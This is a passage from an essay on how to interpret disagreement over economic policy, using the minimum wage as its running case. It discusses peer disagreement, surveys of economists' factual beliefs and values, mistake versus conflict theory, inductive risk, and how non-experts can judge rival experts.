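Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Suppose that one in 10,000 of two billion people consistently sought the truth and avoided self-flattery, and that everyone had 100 long conversations. About 1,000 pairs of truth-seekers should have found each other and stopped having disagreements of this kind. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except perhaps in cult-like relationships.

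Cowen and Hanson's argument is weakest on priors. Theorists disagree about which differences in priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson rely on the standards that people seem to apply when they criticise others. But someone can criticise a colleague for boasting without thinking that the colleague should give way to every equally able opponent. The surveys also concern how people rate themselves, and policy disputes can last for other reasons. For example, two economists may distrust each other's data, or may not know how the other reached an estimate. Cowen and Hanson present their conclusion as tentative, and accept that people can honestly disagree about values.

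Hanson later took a more moderate position in *On Disagreement, Again*. He gives the example of his wife sometimes telling him that he is snoring, which he denies while half asleep. She can comfortably disagree with him because she is awake and he is in no state to judge. He now thinks that someone who can identify a particularly strong way in which the subject impairs most people's judgement, such as intense social pressure to hold one view, may reject an apparent consensus among people of similar expertise. A few weak clues are not enough. He also suggests that people ask themselves whether they usually defer to others who do better than they do on their own favourite tests of intelligence and knowledge, since those who do not are probably stubborn.

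Even if Cowen and Hanson are right about most disputes, their charge applies equally to a policy's supporters and opponents, so it favours neither side.

### When opponents also disagree about everything else

Elga argues that the equal weight view does not apply to every dispute between intelligent and well-informed people, because political opponents seldom count each other as peers. If it did, such people would have to suspend judgement about nearly all of politics.

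He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about it, and the equal weight view does not require her to move halfway.

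A critic might reply that Beth could dismiss Ann's views in the same way, so Ann should treat all these questions as a single dispute. Elga answers that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability. The equal weight view therefore implies nothing about what to believe in the deepest disputes.

This seems to let everyone dismiss dissent. Elga replies that people should still listen to their opponents' arguments, since his view concerns only how much weight to give the disagreement itself. He adds that people who agree on many issues still disagree on some, so they often differ from someone they have good reason to trust. He thinks they should then change their opinions much more than most of them do.

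The charge still has some force. On Elga's account, people should defer most to those who already share their views on related questions. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough, Ann should become *more* confident when she learns that Beth disagrees. Two political camps that reasoned this way would both become more confident when they learned that the other disagreed, although at least one must be moving away from the truth.

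How much the problem affects a policy dispute depends on what the opponents disagree about. Two labour economists who disagree about how many jobs a wage rise will eliminate can judge each other independently of the present dispute by comparing their past forecasts. A libertarian and a trade unionist who disagree about whether the state should set wages at all have probably also disagreed about taxes, strikes and welfare, and may accept no common test of who is usually right.

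### Starting from what trustworthy people think

In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. To avoid trusting only the like-minded, he chooses these people by signs of good judgement that many others would accept, such as academic or business success. People who merely seem impressive to you are likely to share your blind spots. He calls the group's shared outlook "elite common sense", though he chooses its members for their reliability rather than their influence over policy.

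Someone who follows this advice starts with the group's opinion and asks how the group would respond to any further evidence she has. She may disagree with its present opinion if she thinks that evidence would change its members' minds. Beckstead suggests testing this by trying to convince a wide range of them. Winning an argument is a poor test, because a brilliant creationist could out-argue an ordinary student who accepts evolution, and that should hardly change the student's mind.

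Beckstead has no settled rule for combining the opinions of trustworthy people who disagree. He suspects that a simple average gives too much weight to cranks, and suggests discounting outliers. His proposal still counts against strong confidence on either side, and he criticises non-experts who hold very confident and unusual views on unsettled questions such as how best to design taxes. Replying to Beckstead, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that when experts conflict and he cannot follow their arguments, he treats the question as unresolvable for now and plans as if both answers had a substantial probability. When he can follow them and one side's arguments are much stronger, he takes that side, provided some experts also find the matter that clear.

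Beckstead thinks his approach is less helpful in politics and religion, where people are often unwilling to weigh arguments carefully for the sake of accuracy. For the minimum wage, it should work better if we ask people who have something to lose by being wrong how a rise would affect poverty than if we ask which party's policy is best.

### When a supporter should change sides

Suppose people who are equally reliable and equally confident are evenly split over whether a policy will work. On the equal weight view, supporters should lower their confidence that it will work to 50 per cent, and opponents should raise theirs to 50 per cent. On the steadfast view, both may sometimes keep their original confidence. On the total evidence view, a supporter who has misread the studies should become an opponent, but the studies should have made her one before she heard from anyone else. The split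 itself only gives her reason to move towards 50 per cent.

Moving halfway toward a peer's belief is also different from compromising on policy. In the handbook that Baghramian and colleagues edited, the philosopher Simon Căbulea May argues that if a peer's disagreement gives someone a reason to change her political position, it is a reason to correct her own view, not to compromise with her opponent. In the Washington State vote, a wage of about $11.50 would have been halfway between the old minimum and the proposed one, but a voter unsure whether the rise would help had no particular reason to think $11.50 was the right figure.

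Disagreement can turn a supporter of a policy into an opponent if the other side is more numerous, more reliable or more confident. A supporter who is 80 per cent confident that the policy is right and meets two peers who are 20 per cent confident should fall to 40 per cent if she averages all three opinions. If she meets one person whom she would expect to be right in 70 per cent of their disagreements, she should think it 70 per cent likely that the policy is wrong. A single peer can also be enough if he is much surer than she is, since the average of 60 and 10 per cent is 35. By the same averaging, an opponent who is at 20 per cent and meets two peers at 80 should rise to 60 and support the policy.

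## Telling a factual mistake from a clash of values

Moving towards a peer's opinion makes sense when the peer may have noticed a factual error, but less so when you both expect the same effects from a policy and care about different things. We therefore need to know how much of a dispute concerns facts before we treat it as evidence of a mistake.

### Probabilities and weights

A judgement about a policy depends on how likely each possible outcome is and on how good or bad that outcome would be. Decision theorists write the value of a policy like this:

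V(policy) = P(outcome 1) × U(outcome 1) + P(outcome 2) × U(outcome 2) + ...

A policy's value to a person depends on how probable each outcome is if the policy goes ahead and how much weight the person gives that outcome. The person should favour the policy if its value is higher than that of the alternative. People who make an empirical mistake get the probabilities wrong, while people who disagree about values give different weights to the same outcomes.

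Suppose a minimum wage rise would increase pay for 100,000 workers but put either 2,000 or 10,000 others out of work. Anyone judging the rise must decide how likely the larger loss is and how many pay rises would make up for one lost job.

Rosa and Hugh agree on all the facts. Both think heavy losses are 25 per cent likely, so both expect 4,000 lost jobs on average (0.75 × 2,000 + 0.25 × 10,000). Rosa thinks 5 pay rises make up for one lost job. For her, the losses cancel out 20,000 of the 100,000 pay rises, so she supports the policy. Hugh thinks losing a job is so damaging that it takes 60 pay rises to make up for it. For him, it would take 240,000 pay rises to make up for the losses, so he opposes the policy.

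Now suppose both think 20 pay rises make up for one lost job, but Hugh thinks heavy losses are 75 per cent likely. He expects 8,000 lost jobs, which would require 160,000 pay rises to offset, so he is still opposed. Rosa still expects 4,000, which would require 80,000, so she is still in favour. This time they share the same values, so better evidence about job losses could settle their disagreement.

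| | Chance of heavy losses | Expected jobs lost | Pay rises that make up for one lost job | Pay rises needed in total | View of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts: Rosa | 25 per cent | 4,000 | 5 | 20,000 | Supports |
| Same facts: Hugh | 25 per cent | 4,000 | 60 | 240,000 | Opposes |
| Same values: Rosa | 25 per cent | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 | Supports |
| Same values: Hugh | 75 per cent | 8,000 | 20 | 160,000 | Opposes |

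A poll that asked only whether they supported the rise would give the same result in both cases.

Real opponents often differ on both the forecast and the values. Suppose Rosa thinks heavy losses are 25 per cent likely and that 5 pay rises make up for a lost job, while Hugh thinks heavy losses are 75 per cent likely and that it takes 20 pay rises. Hugh would support the rise if he accepted Rosa's forecast, but Rosa would still support it if she accepted his, because by her values it would take only 40,000 pay rises to make up for 8,000 lost jobs. Evidence could end this dispute only by showing that Rosa's forecast is right.

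The formula doesn't work well for some objections. Someone who thinks the state has no right to set wages may think no number of pay rises would justify it, so no weight in the formula can represent that objection.

### Asking what would change each side's mind

A practical way to sort a dispute is to ask each side, before new evidence arrives, which finding would change its mind.

If Rosa and Hugh share the same values but disagree about the facts, they should both name the same number of job losses as the point where they would change sides. If they both think 20 pay rises make up for one lost job, that number is 5,000. Rosa would stop supporting the policy if good studies pointed to more losses than that, and Hugh would stop opposing it if they pointed to fewer. If they agree on the facts but have different values, neither can name a plausible finding about jobs that would change their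 mind. Rosa would support the policy even if it were certain to eliminate 10,000 jobs, and Hugh would oppose it even if it were certain to eliminate only 2,000.

In April 2024, for example, California began requiring large fast-food chains to pay at least $20 an hour. According to the Cato Institute article, the economist Jeffrey Clemens and his colleagues estimated that the state's fast-food employment fell by 2.7 per cent relative to the rest of the country, or about 18,000 jobs. Supporters of minimum wages tend to quote the percentage because it sounds small, while opponents quote the number of jobs without mentioning that the industry employs nearly three-quarters of a million people in the state.

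People who accept that estimate and still disagree about the policy must differ on something else, perhaps how to weigh the loss of 18,000 jobs against higher pay for everyone who kept their jobs. Some supporters say that job losses do not settle the question. Others dispute the facts. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited a study from the University of California, Berkeley, as evidence that the policy was strengthening the economy.

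Asking about more than one outcome is also important. Richard McKenzie argues in the Cato Institute article that employers respond to a higher minimum wage by cutting benefits and demanding more work, which can leave even workers who keep their jobs worse off. Someone who believed this might oppose an increase that eliminated no jobs. If we asked only about job losses, we would wrongly conclude that this person's objection was about values.

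### What divides economists

Friedman attributed most disputes over economic policy to different predictions, but he limited this claim to "disinterested citizens" and said that evidence could refute it. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports one of the most detailed attempts to find out what divides economists.

In the summer of 1996, two surveys went to specialists at the American universities with the 40 leading economics departments. Replies came from 65 labour economists and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending, for response rates of 39 and 66 per cent. The surveys covered 13 proposals, counting twice the two that appeared in both. Respondents marked their opinion of each proposal in their survey on a line from "strongly oppose" (0) to "strongly favor" (100).

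At least 75 per cent of respondents took the same side on only one proposal, a rise of 25 cents a gallon in the petrol tax. On raising the federal minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15, the median answer was 50, and the middle half of the answers ran from 37 to 76. For a typical proposal, opinions varied about as much as if they had been spread evenly along the scale.

The economists also gave their best estimates of facts that seemed relevant to the proposals, such as how a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage would affect teenage employment. The median estimate was a fall of 1 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ran from no change to a fall of 3 per cent. Four further questions concerned values:

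- Should the federal government do more or less to redistribute income?
- Should it do more or less if redistribution did not distort the economy?
- Should policy give more weight to equity or to efficiency?
- Should it give more weight to individual or to social responsibility?

Fuchs and colleagues combined the four answers into a single left-to-right score. They then used regression to see how well that score and the factual estimates predicted support for each proposal. The table gives the share of the variation in support that the score and the estimates could each account for.

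| Proposal | Values alone | Factual estimates alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51 per cent | 3 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 47 per cent | 4 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Make it easier to form a union | 36 per cent | 11 per cent | 41 per cent |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 28 per cent | 20 per cent | 36 per cent |
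| Raise the petrol tax | 21 per cent | 1 per cent | 23 per cent |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 19 per cent | 18 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Fund schools through states, not localities | 11 per cent | 24 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Adopt a value added tax | 8 per cent | 12 per cent | 16 per cent |

Economists' estimates of how many teenage jobs the minimum wage would eliminate were practically useless for predicting whether they supported it. This surprised Fuchs and colleagues, who suggest that labour economists may care more about how the minimum wage distributes income than about how it affects employment. Values also predicted opinions better than factual estimates did for 8 of the other 12 proposals. School funding was the clearest exception, because economists who thought state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, whatever their values.

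Even together, values and factual estimates explained on average only 38 per cent of the variation among labour economists and 27 per cent among public economists. Some of the rest may reflect facts that the survey did not cover or differences in how economists interpreted the questions.

Health economists seem to be divided in a similar way. Fuchs had surveyed 50 leading ones for a 1996 article, and measured their disagreement on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). They averaged 0.77 on policy questions and 0.52 on factual ones, roughly equivalent to splits of 77 to 23 and 88 to 12. The few factual disagreements did not seem to explain the disagreements about policy, which Fuchs and colleagues point out is contrary to Friedman's view. Morrisey and Cawley (2008), in *Health Economists' Views of Health Policy*, also found that American health economists largely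 agreed about facts but were divided on questions that depended on values. For example, 47 per cent wanted the United States to adopt compulsory health insurance for everyone, as in Canada.

### Whether the survey measured values

The most serious doubt about the 1996 survey, which Fuchs and colleagues raise themselves, is whether its values questions measured values. Someone who believes that redistribution badly damages the economy may for that reason say that the government should do less of it and report a preference for efficiency over equity. These answers would then be opinions about policy in general. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), an earlier version of the article, that the answers could be called "meta" or "non-specific" policy preferences. It would not be surprising if someone who favours more redistribution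 in general also favours a higher minimum wage.

Fuchs and colleagues are not persuaded by this interpretation. They note that answers to the four values questions were much more closely related to one another than opinions on the specific policies were, which would be odd if the values answers only summed up those opinions. But they could not devise a test to settle the question.

Some of Fuchs and colleagues' own results suggest that their questions did mix facts with values. When they asked respondents to assume that redistribution would not distort the economy, support for it rose by about 12 points among labour economists and 16 among public economists. So answers to the question without that assumption depended partly on how much respondents expected redistribution to distort the economy. Fuchs and colleagues add that people may want more equality because they expect it to reduce crime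 or strengthen families, and those expectations are also factual beliefs.

The survey was also an incomplete test of Friedman's claim about the minimum wage, because his claim was about poverty and the survey covered only teenage employment. Two economists who both expect a 1 per cent fall in teenage jobs can still disagree about whether poverty will rise or fall.

A more general limit is that the regressions explain why economists' opinions differ, which is different from explaining why economists hold them. If every economist believed that a wage rise would destroy half of all jobs, nearly all of them would presumably oppose it for that reason. But because they all shared the belief, it would explain none of the remaining disagreement.

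### Where economists agree

Economists gave very different answers to many of the factual questions in the 1996 survey, and most were too sure of their own. Fuchs and colleagues asked each respondent for a range that they were 95 per cent confident contained the true figure. On a typical question, 41 per cent of the labour economists gave a range that left out the average of the group's best estimates.

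The labour economists came closest to agreement on how much unions raise their members' wages. Half of them put the figure between 10 and 15 per cent. Fuchs and colleagues credit this agreement to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who spent many years working out why studies of the question had reached different results. They suggest that such work may do more to produce agreement than reviews that only list conflicting findings.

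*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) found much more agreement among a panel of economists from seven top American departments. The University of Chicago's business school regularly asked the panel whether they agreed with a statement about a current issue. Over 80 questions, only 6 per cent of answers opposed the panel's consensus, and 32 of the questions drew no opposing answers.

The economists on the panel agreed most on questions with a large academic literature. On those questions, the share who rejected the consensus was about 8 percentage points lower than on questions nobody had studied, and the share who were uncertain was about 25 points lower. The panel was most divided over whether fracking, a method of extracting natural gas that was then expanding rapidly, would significantly increase American exports. Roughly equal numbers agreed, disagreed and were uncertain.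 There was little research on the question and no obvious partisan divide.

Gordon and Dahl also looked for rival camps on the panel. Economists who worked in the same department or had trained at the same university were no more likely than others to agree with one another. On some questions, one answer reflected confidence in free markets and the other reflected concern about inequality or market failure. Gordon and Dahl found no sign of conservative and liberal camps that consistently gave opposite answers to these questions.

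Their definition of consensus was generous, because it did not count uncertain economists as disagreeing with anyone. When they counted "agree", "disagree" and "uncertain" as separate answers, 30 per cent of responses differed from the most common one. The choice of questions may matter too. The panel's statements about fracking and about whether the Federal Reserve's policies would increase growth were predictions, whereas Fuchs and colleagues asked for opinions on proposals. In a survey of 464 economists published in 1992, Richard Alston and his colleagues found considerable agreement overall, but their seven questions about what the government should do scored 0.83 for disagreement, where 1 is an even split among three answers.

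The choice of questions probably does not explain the whole difference between the two studies, since Gordon and Dahl found no camps even on questions where values could easily have affected the answers. Still, if economists usually agree about effects they have studied thoroughly, a long-running dispute over a well-studied policy is more likely to involve values than a dispute over a new policy is.

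### Whether learning facts changes policy views

Robin Hanson, one of the economists who argued that most lasting disagreement is dishonest, concludes from the surveys that values almost entirely determine economists' views on policy, even though economists think the facts they spend years studying influence them. In *On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he begins his health economics course each year by assuring students that the data will not change their opinions on health policy.

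Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan replied in *Hanson's Mistake*, on the blog Bet On It. Caplan says that many studies do find the expected relationship between people's factual beliefs and their policy opinions. He takes Hanson's real point to be that factual beliefs don't help predict policy opinions once we know a person's values. But learning facts may change those values. In Caplan's experience, for example, studying health economics can undermine the belief that nobody should put a price on human life.

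If Caplan is right, Hanson's statistics could understate the influence of facts. Suppose a student learns how many lives a health service could save by moving money from one treatment to another, decides that putting a price on life is acceptable after all, and then supports a limit on spending for each patient. The facts changed her opinion, but a regression that includes her new values would attribute her support to those values.

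The results published in 1996 are less bleak than Hanson's summary. On their own, factual estimates were statistically significant predictors of opinion on 6 of the 13 proposals, which means chance alone would rarely produce so strong a relationship. When Fuchs and colleagues took values into account, the estimates remained significant predictors for 4. So factual beliefs mattered for some policies but had little detectable effect on others, including the minimum wage.

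These figures cannot show whether people change their minds when they learn something, because each economist answered only once. Economists may also adjust their factual beliefs to suit their values. Friedman himself thought that both experts and laypeople were tempted to do this.

The survey included a randomised experiment in which half of the labour economists answered the factual questions before giving their policy opinions. This group was less likely to support higher welfare payments. Thinking about the facts first may have changed some opinions, but the result could easily be chance, because the order made no significant difference to the average answer on any other policy. Hanson calls Caplan's suggestion a slim hope, though he would like to test it with data on how opinions change over time.

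### Mistake theory and conflict theory

The writer Scott Alexander describes two views of political disagreement in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Mistake theorists see politics as something like medicine, where everyone wants the patient to recover but people disagree about the diagnosis or the treatment. Conflict theorists see politics as a war between groups that want different things, so they think debate matters less than which group has more power.

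Alexander adds an easy and a hard version of each theory:

- In easy mistake theory, the answers are simple and the people who reject them are foolish.
- In hard mistake theory, the questions are difficult and the evidence is incomplete. Alexander gives the conflicting studies of the minimum wage as an example.
- In easy conflict theory, bad people want bad things.
- In hard conflict theory, people have different but understandable views of what a good society is like.

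Hard conflict theory is closest to what this report calls a contested value. But people with similar values can also be in conflict. A restaurant owner and a waiter may agree about how a wage rise would affect each of them, and even about how much a fair-minded person should care about each effect, yet the owner opposes the rise because he would have to pay for it. In that case, an outsider can learn from their disagreement who would gain and lose, but very little about whether the rise is a good idea.

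Alexander thought conflict theory was probably less helpful than mistake theory, though he was less sure than he had once been. Ngo (2018) disputes this in *In defence of conflict theory*. The blog Omniorthogonal (2018) goes further, arguing that nobody can think seriously about politics without recognising that conflict is a basic part of human life. Its author suspects that people favour mistake theory because the prospect of endless conflict frightens them.

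Other critics objected to the contrast itself, and Alexander collected their comments in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake*. One compared the two theories to two amateur carpenters, one who thinks wood is joined with nails and one who thinks it is joined with screws. Another pointed out that rent-seeking (using political influence to gain wealth at other people's expense), an idea Alexander had associated with mistake theorists, is about conflicting interests. A third said that even if a scientist is working for the rich, his opponents need to show that his claims are false, because otherwise people will believe him. Alexander accepted that both theories look ridiculous in their extreme forms and that everyone combines them to some degree.

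Alexander later made a stronger case against simple conflict theory in *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose someone who earns $1 million a year would save $50,000 from a tax cut. If a million other rich people are already campaigning for it, one more will hardly affect the result, so a purely selfish person would leave the campaigning to them and still get the tax cut if it passed. Alexander also thinks people often neglect their material interests. In 2017 the United States limited a tax deduction that had saved many well-paid professionals in high-tax states thousands of dollars a year, and they protested very little. Arguments about vaccines are far more heated, although hardly anyone on either side would benefit if their own side were wrong.

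This argument is strongest against the idea that ordinary people's political opinions follow their financial interests. It is weaker when a few companies or unions have a great deal at stake, and Alexander accepts that taxes, labour unions and health care may involve real material conflicts. It also mostly doesn't apply to disagreements over values, because people can have very different ideas of justice without expecting to gain from them.

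Alexander's own explanation is that people mostly support political positions that make them feel good about themselves, and then find the arguments for those positions convincing. This makes it less informative to ask people what would change their minds. For example, he describes people who first denied that the planet was warming, then denied that humans were responsible, and then said that warming was not bad enough to be worth stopping. Evidence can at least partly test each of these factual claims, but refuting one did not end the dispute. He still thinks that strong enough evidence changes some minds. We can therefore learn more from whether people changed their opinions when the finding they had named arrived than from what they said beforehand.

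### How much evidence is enough

So far we have assumed that people can settle the facts first and apply their values afterwards. The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

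Research on the minimum wage involves the same kind of choice. The Cato Institute article describes a 1982 review in which every study found that minimum wages reduced teenage employment, but only about half of the estimates were statistically significant. Supporters of minimum wages have used this to cast doubt on the job losses. By convention, economists usually call a result significant if, when there is no real effect, chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. A strict standard makes them less likely to report job losses that never happened, but more likely to miss real ones. Someone especially worried about unemployment might reasonably prefer a less strict standard. Two economists could therefore agree about every number in a study but disagree about whether it "shows" job losses.

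The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. In the minimum wage case, an economist could report an 80 per cent chance of job losses and leave a legislature to decide whether that is high enough to act on.

Reporting probabilities helps, but it may not remove every value judgement. Rudner had already argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports that figure. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas pointed to choices that researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. In research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting doubtful cases as cancer makes dioxin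 look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary regulation, while counting them as harmless makes it look safer, and people may suffer. The final probability depends partly on how the pathologist classified those slides.

Douglas thinks values can properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are not evidence themselves. Hoping that dioxin is safe is no reason to think that it is. Values also don't make all the evidence uncertain. If minimum wages had no effect on jobs, we would expect some of the estimates in the 1982 review to be positive. They were all negative, which is hard to explain by chance alone, though researchers or journals might have held back studies with other results.

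### Whether a value can be mistaken

Hugh thought it took 60 pay rises to make up for one lost job, and Rosa thought it took 5. Whether either could be mistaken depends on whether there are objective truths about value.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values. One of his reasons was that moral codes vary so much between societies and between groups within a society. He accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree about matters on which there is a truth. But scientists usually disagree because they draw different conclusions from too little evidence. Mackie thought moral disagreements came instead from different ways of life, and that people mainly approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, not the other way round. If people's ways of life explain their moral beliefs,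 we do not need to suppose that some societies have perceived moral truths and others have missed them.

Mackie argues that the pattern of moral disagreement is easier to explain if there are no objective values. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is more careful than the claim that people would agree on a policy if it were right.

Realists reply that they can explain the pattern too. David Brink argued in 1984 that many moral disputes depend on disagreements about non-moral facts, such as the effects of a policy, and that people also reason badly or let prejudice influence them. David Enoch adds that moral questions often affect people's interests, which distort their judgement. For example, someone with a comfortable income has a motive to believe that morality does not require giving much of it away. Mathematicians have much less at stake when deciding whether to accept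 a theorem, so it is not surprising that they agree more often.

How well this reply works depends on how much disagreement would remain among people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without bias. Nobody has been able to observe such people. A realist can also say that some moral questions are very difficult. Still, the more such people would disagree, the stronger Mackie's explanation looks.

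Neither Mackie's position nor the realists' supports the claim that a policy must be wrong because people disagree about its aims. If Mackie is right, there is no objectively correct number of pay rises for Hugh or Rosa to have found. If the realists are right, either of them could be the one who is mistaken.

People can still argue about weights without first settling the debate about realism. According to the Cato Institute article, some supporters of minimum wages point out that food stamps and rent controls can also reduce low-wage employment, yet people still consider those programmes worthwhile. Someone who accepts lower employment as a result of food stamps but rejects a similar reduction from a minimum wage rise needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, such as who loses their jobs or how much the poorest families gain. If there isn't, the person has a reason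 to change one of the two opinions, though not necessarily the one about wages.

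## Whose disagreement counts, and for what

No training could qualify an economist to tell Hugh how many pay rises make up for one lost job, but economists may know better than he does how many jobs a rise will eliminate. If they disagree, he has to decide which of them to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes studying the question yourself from judging the reliability of the people who have studied it. The first is unpromising because experts have training that you lack, so philosophers have looked for signs of reliability that an outsider can check.

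### Comparing rival experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests that a novice can compare two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, as well as how many other experts agree with each.

A layperson who hears two economists debate the minimum wage can look up the current wage but usually can't judge whether a statistical comparison of two states is sound. Goldman thinks the debate may still be informative, because an economist who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. But a novice may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only sounds good, and quick, smooth replies may just show practice. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide in settings such as court cases, where people pay a lot for a convincing manner.

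Counting heads fails when experts copy one another, as it did with the five blocs of economists. Goldman makes the condition exact. Suppose an economist believes that a wage rise will increase poverty (call this H) and a colleague agrees with her. His agreement adds to the evidence for H only if:

P(he agrees | she believes H, and H is true) > P(he agrees | she believes H, and H is false)

Suppose one person agrees with another's conclusion. If he would endorse 80 per cent of her conclusions whether they were true or false, his agreement adds no evidence for this one. If he would endorse 80 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones, his agreement doubles the odds that it is true. He can be this discerning without doing his own research, and it may be enough that he listened to her reasons and looked for flaws she missed.

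Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that opinions can add evidence even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes is less clear than it looks. If the disciples chose him after comparing several gurus' predictions, their loyalty is some evidence that he is worth following. Still, when the numbers on each side are fairly even, Goldman seems right that the smaller group may be the better guide if its members are more reliable and think more independently.

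A degree or professional licence shows that established experts were satisfied with its holder. That is reassuring if those experts know their subject, but a field that shares a mistake can also pass it on to the people it certifies. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their many qualifications. In a policy dispute, credentials may not help much, because economists on both sides often have equally good ones.

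Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman describes a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole difference, since companies may choose to fund research on their most promising drugs. But people who speak against their own interests, such as a restaurant owner who supports a higher minimum wage, deserve extra attention. Interests are less useful for choosing between two experts who both have something to gain. Their influence is also hard to detect when it affects a whole field, for example if researchers competing for funds all exaggerate the strength of their evidence.

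Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has expertise, without learning any astronomy.

The effects of a policy are harder to observe than an eclipse. By 2020 anyone could look up how many people had jobs in Washington State, but not how many would have had jobs if voters had rejected the wage rise. Outsiders can more easily check forecasts of things they can observe, such as next year's unemployment rate, though they seldom have the records they need. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years collecting about 28,000 predictions from 284 forecasters, including officials, professors and journalists. According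 to Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, these predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and usually less accurate than simply extrapolating past trends.

### Whether there is an expert to find

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman doubts that outsiders can identify the right expert in politics. In an abstract quoted in Kling's *Jeffrey Friedman on expertise in public policy*, he points out that any expert may be wrong, and that non-experts can neither reliably settle disputes between experts nor notice when a consensus is mistaken. Only complex political problems require expertise, but if anyone has it, we are unlikely to know who.

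One of Kling's readers objected that people who could not judge expertise at all could not sensibly choose a refrigerator or buy shares in a company. If competition and trial and error solve the problem in markets, the reader added, they could also work among America's many states, counties and cities. But a buyer soon learns whether a refrigerator keeps food cold, while a state that raises its minimum wage may never be sure what the rise did. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest for policies whose effects are slow or hard to separate from other causes. It does not help people who argue from disagreement, though, because they cannot tell whether the critic is right either.

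The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that social scientists may also have too little agreed knowledge for anyone to defer to. He is responding to Jason Brennan's proposal to give more political power to people who know more social science. Brennan compares good political judgement to the skill of a pilot or a surgeon. Reiss answers that pilots and passengers both want to arrive safely, and pilots know how to achieve that. In politics, he says, people have many vague and conflicting goals, and even when they agree on one, perhaps nobody knows which measures will achieve it.

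Reiss distinguishes "feeble" facts from "robust" ones. A feeble fact is the true answer to a fully specified question, given certain value judgements, and it may cease to hold if any detail changes. A robust fact still holds when some details change. "Free trade boosts GDP" would be a robust fact if it were true. A feeble one might be that certain trade policies raised Victorian England's GDP in the short term, on one measure and compared with particular alternatives. Two economists can seem to contradict each other because they have generalised from different feeble facts, both of which may be true. The useful question is then which fact comes from a setting that resembles the case at hand. Reiss asks, for example, whether Turkey today is more like nineteenth-century England or nineteenth-century Portugal.

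Economists may disagree even on a precise question, because they have different standards of evidence. David Card and Alan Krueger compared New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. They found that employment had, if anything, gone up. Paul Krugman, who had expected minimum wages to reduce employment, later wrote that there was no evidence that raising them did so from a level as low as America's. David Neumark and William Wascher surveyed a wider range of studies and concluded that minimum wages reduce employment among low-skilled workers.

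When mainstream economists do agree, as many do about free trade, Reiss attributes their agreement to conformism. Almost all of them learned the same theory, economists who reject it publish in their own journals, and people may choose a field because it suits what they already believe. He would presumably explain the consensus that Gordon and Dahl found on their panel the same way, since its members all came from seven top departments.

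This is a good reason to look beyond a single school of thought, but dissent elsewhere does not prove that a consensus is conformist, because almost every view has dissenters somewhere. Goldman would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions. Dellsén's argument also counts against Reiss here, since the economists on the panel disagreed about many other questions, though people with the same training can disagree often and still share mistakes that come from it.

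### How visible dissent can mislead

The public usually sees only part of an expert dispute, and the experts it hears from most often may not be the most reliable. In Tetlock's study, the experts most prominent in the news media made especially bad forecasts.

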